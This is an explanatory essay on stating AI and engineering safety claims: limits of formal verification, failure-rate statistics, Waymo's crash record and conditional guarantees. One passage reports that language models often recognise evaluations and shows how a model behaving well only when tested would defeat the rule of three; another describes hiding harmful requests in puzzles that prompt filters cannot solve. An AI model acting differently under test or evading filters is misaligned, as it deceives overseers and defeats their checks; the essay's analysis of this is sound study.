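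Convergence is easy to misreport. An engineer might truthfully write that the method provably converges and that its current estimate is 1 per cent. A manager could restate this as "we have proved that the risk is at most 1 per cent", which is false because, as Ammann says, the calculation may so far have missed a whole region of possibilities.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, took its advocates to be promising failure rates of zero and said that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable goal. Ammann replies that this leaves out the middle ground of proven bounds. The 2024 proposal does fit that middle ground. But Tegmark and Omohundro had written of a path that "guarantees" safe AGI, so Dickson had some basis for his stronger reading.

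### Bounds that are true and useless

A sound model does not have to be exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if no one knows the temperature. The model of people in the warehouse was also inexact in this way. But a model can allow so many possibilities that the result is no longer useful.

Interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with ranges in place of single numbers, shows how this happens. To subtract one range from another, it takes the lowest and highest results that could occur:

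[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Suppose x lies in [0, 1]. Then x − x is always 0, but the naive rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1], because it treats the two x's as unrelated numbers. The answer is sound, since the range contains 0, but the range is twice as wide as the one for x itself.

This gets much worse over many steps. Suppose the truck's speed v starts between 0 and 1 m/s, and the brakes halve it in each step, so that the new speed is v − 0.5v. After 20 steps the truck is moving at less than a millionth of a metre per second. Naive interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1] after one step and [−1, 1.25] after two. The width of the range grows by half in each step, reaching about 3,300 m/s after 20. A gatekeeper that relied on this calculation would never let the truck drive.

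Here the engineer can write 0.5v instead of v − 0.5v. In harder cases the analysis has to track which quantities depend on each other, or split the ranges into pieces. With ten pieces, x − x comes out within [−0.1, 0.1]. But splitting each of six variables into ten pieces makes a million combinations, and a neural network has far more than six variables.

Ammann proposes a sound overapproximation for biology too. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would avoid simulating a whole human body, which Dickson had thought necessary. The check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

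The proposal also illustrates how a model that is sound for one claim can be unsound for a related one. The bacterium that causes diphtheria gets its toxin gene from a virus that infects only bacteria. The virus doesn't need to enter a human cell to contribute to harm, so a model that is sound for the claim "will not infect people" may fail for "will not harm people".

### The model, the specification and the weights

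Dickson mainly objects that any guarantee will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. When NASA's Perseverance lander reached Mars, engineers had proved things about its onboard software, but not that it would land. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. On this view, someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

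Ammann concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model only has to be sound, and that run-time monitoring is a further defence when it isn't. Moving the problem to the model can also be worthwhile. For the warehouse truck, this left only a few numbers to measure, though it helps much less when the model has to include a human immune system.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more boldly that an accurate enough world model must be possible, because the AI systems people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, and to do that they would have to predict the world well. This doesn't quite follow. To do harm, an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, and it can choose a plan whose results are easy to predict, while the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.

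Human behaviour makes this especially hard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as free to do anything within some set, and requiring the system to be safe whatever they choose. If the set is large, the car boxed in on the highway has no safe move, but if it is small, someone will eventually do something outside it, which the proof doesn't cover.

Another objection is that nobody can write the specification. Tom Dietterich argues that proving safety in an open world would need perfect knowledge of one's own ignorance. Ammann replies that engineers can specify less, marking off the states a particular system must not enter without trying to define everything people value. They can also let a clever controller run for as long as a simple backup could still bring the system back to safety, which means looking only a couple of steps ahead. This works well for a power grid, whose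 dangerous states engineers know. Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because language is too open. The two sides largely agree about that.

Part of this dispute is about which claim has to be proved. Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans wildly beyond current science, since biologists don't even know what much human RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues write of machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". A machine could meet a narrow version of that specification by comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, but this would not protect against a pathogen that was not on the list.

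Hatfield-Dodds also argues that network weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are intractable. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as networks grow. They did verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which had 300 neurons each. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof that treats weights as exact real numbers is irrelevant to the machine that runs them. The governor's trouble with "not a number" is a small example of this problem.

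Steve Omohundro, in his work with Tegmark, answers by proposing to replace the network with ordinary software. AI tools would extract the method that a network has learned and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check. Hatfield-Dodds expects such code to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. The gatekeeper is a different answer, because it checks the AI's outputs rather than its weights. This seems to meet the objection for an output like a program or a timetable, but it does not for advice to a patient, because the verifier would need a model of what the patient will do with the advice.

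### What no verifier can do

Some mathematicians have tried to settle the matter with impossibility theorems, most of which derive from one that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it behaves that way.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They call a model aligned if its outputs pass a given test for its inputs, and conclude that no procedure can decide this for an arbitrary model. Because the result depends on the model being arbitrary, it doesn't stop a developer who can choose which system to build. They argue that engineers can build aligned systems out of parts already proved aligned, and should require them to finish in a finite number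 of steps. A network that performs a fixed number of operations on inputs of limited size always finishes, so a developer could in principle check every input, but doing so would take too much computation.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. The system is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

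A simplified version of the argument uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop. The program runs forever if the system answers yes, and stops if the system answers no or declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so a safe system declines, and the program stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out in a minute and give the correct answer, which the system could not give.

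The theorem is sound, but its definition of "safe" is unrelated to injuries, and a system fails its definition of "AGI" if a human beats it on one contrived question. A gatekeeper may withhold approval, so the result is compatible with using one.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that is closer to practice, about filters that inspect prompts before they reach a language model. If certain cryptographic puzzles are as hard as experts believe, there are models for which a filter with less computing power than the model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Such a filter has to block both kinds of prompt or let both through. A gatekeeper that demands proofs avoids this problem by blocking any output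 that lacks one, but its usefulness is then limited by the share of good outputs that come with proofs.

### How verified systems have fared

The best-known verified program is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues published the first proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code in the language C. The proof establishes that the C code never does anything its specification forbids. In its original form it assumed that:

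- the compiler translates the C code correctly;
- several hundred lines of hand-written assembly code, and the code that starts the system up, are correct;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches properly;
- the hardware works as described, and no attached device writes to memory behind the processor's back.

For some processors, researchers later removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The other assumptions still matter to anyone who builds a product on seL4, and the proof does not cover the applications that run on it.

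Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied what happens when such assumptions fail. They found 16 bugs in three verified systems that spread their work over several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs made the tool report success when the underlying prover had crashed, so incorrect programs could pass.

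Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which the proofs covered. This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, and that testers should focus on the boundaries of what the proofs cover. The team built a tool to test those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Software can still fail outside the part that was proved. Lean-zip is a compression library with proofs in Lean, but a 156-byte file falsely marked as containing several exabytes of data could make it run out of memory and crash. Its developers had verified the compression but not the code that reads the file's header. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told a similar story, according to Inc. Russia. He said the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws.

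AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents joint work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and wrote proofs, which the kernel of another proof system, Rocq, checked. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines.

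The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Comparing that with seL4's 20 person-years makes Claude's work look more impressive than it was, because Claude proved mainly that programs do not crash, while the seL4 team proved that the kernel does its whole job correctly.

Still, the result covers far more than testing could, because it holds for every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that survived years of fuzzing because it appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory.

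"Claude verified 123 libraries" would be a bad summary, though. EconoTimes lists the limits:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library, and not everything the libraries can do.
- Each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could pass, unless its test included an assertion about the picture.
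- The programs run on a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and so run different compiled code.
- Claude patched some of the libraries, and for those the proofs hold only for the patched code.

Anthropic has published many of the proofs and the components they depend on, as well as specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so outsiders can check these limits.

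The Signal proofs have limits of the same kind. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. The researchers also assumed that the low-level cryptographic components work correctly. More generally, Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

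Nobody has comparable results for AI systems acting in the physical world. The programme closest to that goal is Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA funds and David Dalrymple directs. The programme changed course in November 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA cancelled the second phase of a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the needed abilities, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

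ARIA also widened the programme's mathematical toolkit. The programme's target was originally the control of physical systems, but it now includes software, hardware and groups of interacting AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and water plants.

Critics might take this as a retreat from the physical world. Dalrymple instead says that AI is advancing faster than expected, so the programme has to have an effect sooner, and that results come faster in information technology. Both readings fit the facts. A verified firewall would do little to settle the argument, because Hatfield-Dodds already likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, and Dickson's doubts are about the physical world.

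## Stating the claim as a probability

Nobody can yet prove much about AI systems that act in the physical world, so most safety claims about them concern how often they fail. The numbers in these claims can mean quite different things.

### A count, a belief or a bound

Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck tells a buyer that the chance of a strike is one in 10,000 per operating hour.

The claim may be an observed failure rate, for example that the maker's trucks hit six people in 60,000 hours of operation. The maker should give both the number of strikes and the hours, because one strike in 10,000 hours is the same rate based on much less evidence. With six strikes, a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the count) runs from about 0.4 to 2.2 strikes per 10,000 hours, while with one strike it runs from 0.03 to 5.6. A buyer can check an observed rate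 by going through the logs and asking what counted as a strike and who would have noticed one.

The probability may be somebody's degree of belief. For example, the truck is about to get new software that nobody has run for long, and an engineer puts the chance that it will fail to recognise people in wheelchairs at 5 per cent. A statement like this should name the engineer, the date and the evidence. A single outcome cannot refute it, since the engineer never ruled the fault out. The buyer can only look at many faults to which the same engineer gave a 5 per cent chance and see whether about one in 20 occurred.

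The probability may also be a proven bound. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss at most one person in 1,000, and they fail independently, then both miss the same person at most once in a million. This proof depends on independence. Dust in the air could blind both sensors at once, and without independence the best provable bound is one in 1,000. The maker should therefore state the bound together with its inputs, and a checker should focus mostly on the inputs.

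Many published figures mix these. Here the one in 1,000 probably came from a count, and the independence from someone's judgement.

### The rule of three

Often the count is zero. Suppose a system fails with the same unknown chance p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 per cent:

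(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can claim only that the death rate is below about 10 per cent. The same rule gives the 30,000 strike-free hours that the truck's maker needed.

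The 95 per cent describes the method, not this particular truck. If 20 makers each test a truck whose true rate is exactly at the limit, on average one will get a clean run by luck and will want to advertise it.

One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A maker whose truck hits someone during the trial therefore needs about 47,000 hours in total to support the original claim. After a repair, the count starts again at zero.

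The rule is impractical for very rare failures. Aircraft regulators want a system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

Driving deaths are more common than that. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would cover in 12.5 years. If there were no deaths in all those miles, the trial would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars are 20 per cent better would take about 11 billion miles.

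Fleet size matters a lot here. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that the robotaxi company Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. By September 2026, it was giving roughly 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

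### Butler and Finelli, and the Bayesian replies

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no known method avoided the billion hours of testing. One hope was to use a model to extrapolate from the gaps between failures, which grow as engineers remove bugs, but the projection has to reach far beyond any data that could confirm it.

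Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of the three will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson (1986) also had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program, ran each version on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

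Bayesian statisticians start from a degree of belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that this does not help someone who starts out ignorant. Suppose the assessor at first treats all failure rates λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's belief about λ has density t·e^(−λt), and the chance of surviving another T hours works out as

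t / (t + T)

A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. An assessor needs about a billion hours of operation without a failure to be as sure of a ten-hour flight as aircraft regulators want.

A better reply is that assessors are not ignorant, since they know how engineers built the system. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, let the assessor start with some probability θ that the software contains no fault at all. If it does contain one, the assessor assumes whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. Write x for the chance that faulty software survives the first t hours. Then the chance of surviving a second period of the same length, given a clean first one, is

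(θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

If θ is 90 per cent, this is at least 97.4 per cent for any x. If θ is 50 per cent, it is at least about 83 per cent. Without such a starting belief, the figure was 50 per cent.

That is a real gain, but the assessor has to justify θ. A machine-checked proof could justify it for a small program like the truck's speed governor, but nobody could defend a 90 per cent chance that a neural network for driving has no faults. Butler and Finelli were therefore right about testing on its own, and the Bayesian replies mainly help people who already have other good evidence.

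### Waymo's crash record

Ordinary crashes are common enough to count, and Waymo's driverless cars have the largest published record. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

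| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. If the human figures are exact, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the reductions are roughly 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones.

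But the human figures aren't exact, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, using an estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 1,024 would be about 696 and the reduction would be 74 per cent, which is still large.

Waymo was less careful in a September 2026 statement, which called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The figure is 1,024 minus 183, a central estimate of the number of crashes avoided. Waymo converted crashes to people in a footnote by assuming at least one injury per crash. The number of crashes avoided could be near 810 through chance alone, and would be about 513 without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo could accurately have written "an estimated 841 injury crashes".

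Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, using methods from their peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the record. It also quotes a supporter who agrees that some of the work would be more credible if outsiders did it, but adds that "no one else has picked up the baton".

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has since done so for the earlier miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, covered about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. They read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. When no two of them agreed, they discussed the crash. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with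 a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. But Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in only 68 per cent of the crashes they rated as definitely reportable, so they probably counted too many crashes against Waymo.

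The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the gap between them in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Waymo estimates a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues estimate about 76 per cent. Both results favour Waymo, but the 90 per cent figure alone doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of streets.

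The result also depends on which drivers Waymo is compared with. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and many who drive old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models. So newer cars explain little of the difference. Professional drivers are a harder comparison. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) rejects that claim. Waymo points out that no public data on taxis and ride-hailing allow a full comparison.

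Comparing crash rates can also mislead if the rates count different things. The average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so police records show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 makes the robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

Trends have a similar problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. But in June 2025 the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts, which may explain part of the fall.

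### What the record leaves out

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers in the same areas would have been involved in only about one over that distance. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per 100 million miles, compared with about 2.2 for human drivers.

The longer record includes deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars before the end of June 2026, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. At the human rate of 2.2, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. If Waymo had only two, this suggests that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers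 are, but the result does not quite meet the usual 5 per cent standard. The calculation is rough because the human rate comes from slightly different years and streets. Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show exactly how much of the fall in injuries is due to cars being empty.

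The comparison also excludes freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after several had driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so these incidents would not have shown up in an injury rate even if the comparison had covered freeways.

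A crash rate reflects a dangerous driving habit only after the habit has hurt someone. For example, federal investigators are looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after a software update meant to prevent this. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

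Waymo's record doesn't apply to its competitors either. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but a company with a reassuring mix could still have a very high crash rate.

Within these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. Two teams used different human benchmarks, and even the less favourable end of each interval is far from "no difference".

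### When the record stops applying

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the trial, which may not be true if the owner uses the system somewhere new. The cities in Waymo's figures get no appreciable snow, so 271 million miles there are almost no evidence of how the cars would drive in a blizzard. Software changes can also make the trial unrepresentative, and they are harder to notice. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. Its figure is therefore an average that includes versions no longer in use, and it applies to the current version only if updates rarely make the cars less safe.

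An adversary causes a more drastic failure. Suppose a program misbehaves on exactly one 64-bit input. Someone who tries a billion random inputs per second has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it within a year. An attacker who reads the code may find it in an afternoon, and can then use it every time. The tester correctly measured a tiny failure rate on random inputs, but the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For a system that people want to abuse, a tester should report how much effort the attackers made before they succeeded or gave up, and what skill and access they had.

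Sometimes a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut their pollution while it lasted. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Language models can also often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

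This weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. A tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure would normally claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. But only about 300 of those tests show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so for that behaviour the tester can only claim a rate below one in 100. If the model recognises every test, the tester can claim nothing about how it behaves otherwise. A model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, but a tester who relies on all 3,000 results has to show that it does.

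### Conformal prediction

Some statistical methods come with a theorem, so these worries may seem not to apply to them. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), is the best known. It puts a guaranteed margin of error around the output of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands.

Suppose the truck predicts where each person will be half a second from now. The maker wants a margin that is wide enough 95 per cent of the time.

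1. Record the prediction errors for 999 people who played no part in training the predictor.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 950th. Say it is 0.4 metres.
4. Around each new prediction, keep clear of a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres.

To prove this, we add the next person's error to the 999, which makes 1,000. If the next person is no different from the others, this error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 950, in which case it is at most 0.4 metres. Ties can only raise the chance that it is at most 0.4 metres. The proof also holds for a bad predictor, but the circle is wider.

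The theorem assumes exchangeability, the statistical term for "no different from the others", which means that every ordering of the 1,000 people is equally likely. Once staff begin to cut in front of the truck, they are no longer exchangeable with the people in the recordings, and the theorem no longer covers this warehouse.

The guarantee is also an average over everybody. If 5 per cent of people run and the rest walk, the circle could be right for every walker but wrong for every runner, and the runners are most at risk. Nor does the guarantee solve the shortage of data, because the maker needs at least 999,999 recorded errors to guarantee that the circle is wrong for at most one prediction in a million.

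*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) offers one partial remedy, which is to widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after each success. This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target however people change their behaviour. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, which would be fine for a weather forecast, whereas the truck may need to hit a few people's circles before it adjusts.

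### "Very unlikely"

Many safety claims contain no number. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the problem this causes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his staff had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they meant, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

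Kent proposed fixed ranges for such phrases. American intelligence agencies now have an official scale, in a 2015 directive on analytic standards, and other fields have their own:

| Phrase | US intelligence | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% (the UN's climate panel, the IPCC) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% (IPCC) |
| Remote | 1–5% | between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 per flight hour (US aircraft certification) |

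When intelligence analysts call a chance "remote", they mean a probability at least a thousand times as large as what aircraft engineers mean by the word. The analysts' figure is for an event, while the engineers' is for an hour of flight.

Publishing a scale does not solve this, because readers don't use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities phrases such as "very unlikely" conveyed. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even when readers had the scale in front of them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the study in 24 countries. People generally read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC meant, so "very unlikely" sounded more likely than intended. Putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 per cent)", brought readers closer to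 the intended meaning.

Some experts prefer words because a number can suggest more precision than they have. That is a fair objection to "7.3 per cent", but a range such as "between 1 and 20 per cent" can express the imprecision, and a reader can still disagree with it. The period matters too. If a "very unlikely" crash means a 5 per cent chance on each trip, a commuter making two trips a day would expect a crash every ten days on average. Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models, "very low" and "low", raise the same questions of how low the risk is and over what period.

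### A template

A probability claim that avoids these problems could follow this pattern:

> In *these conditions*, *this version of the system* causes *this harm* at most *this many times* per *hour, mile or use*, with *this much* confidence. The figure is *an observed rate, a named person's judgement, or a bound proved in a stated model*. It comes from *this many events* in *this much use*, between *these dates*. *These people* counted the events, and *these people* measured the use. The figure does not cover *these harms and conditions*, and it no longer applies when *these things change*.

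A comparison with human drivers also has to say which drivers and which roads. With the results of Teoh and colleagues, the claim might read:

From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.32 times as many crashes per mile as human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40) on streets other than freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. This is an observed rate, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, over several software versions. Three IIHS researchers decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and Waymo supplied its own mileage. The figure does not cover freeways, snow or other companies' cars, and there are too few miles to compare deaths. It needs to be measured again whenever Waymo enters a new kind of road or climate, or makes a major change to its software.

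## Stating the claim as a conditional guarantee

A proof holds only within its model, and a measured failure rate holds only while conditions stay much the same. A conditional guarantee writes these limits into the claim:

> If A holds, the chance of harm is at most δ.

Here A is the list of assumptions, and δ is a proved or measured figure for the probability of harm when A holds. If harm is impossible under A, δ is zero. But people near the machine can get hurt whether or not A holds, so they need a figure that covers both cases.

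### From a conditional claim to an overall figure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a standard rule of probability:

P(harm) = P(harm | A)·P(A) + P(harm | not A)·P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(harm | A) is at most δ. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever A is false. This gives a simple limit:

chance of harm ≤ δ + chance that A is false

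Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck proves that the chance of a strike within a year is at most one in a million, provided that five assumptions hold. They concern the floor, the brakes, the sensors, the controller's reaction time and the speed of the people nearby. An engineer judges each assumption 99.5 per cent likely to hold all year. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent. Adding the one in a million gives a limit of 2.5001 per cent on the chance of a strike. This limit holds however the assumptions are related. If they are independent, it falls only slightly, to 2.48 per cent.

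A better proof would barely lower the limit. With δ at one in a billion, it is still 2.5 per cent, while raising the probability of a single assumption from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent lowers it to 2.1 per cent. To reach an overall limit of two in a million, the maker would need each assumption's chance of failing to be at most one in 5 million, and nobody can be that sure about a floor. The proof is still useful because it lets the engineer concentrate on the five assumptions.

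The 2.5 per cent is also a degree of belief, since it comes mostly from the engineer's judgement. It does not mean that 25 trucks in every 1,000 will hit someone. If the maker has misjudged how slippery warehouse floors are, the guarantee may fail for the whole fleet at once.

The limit is often too pessimistic, because a false assumption does not always cause harm. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. This is much lower than the worst-case limit of one in 1,000, but somebody now also has to defend the estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed.

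One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a typical argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers would still go unretracted. Ord and colleagues recommend judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. A theorem prover checks the calculations but not the theory or the model.

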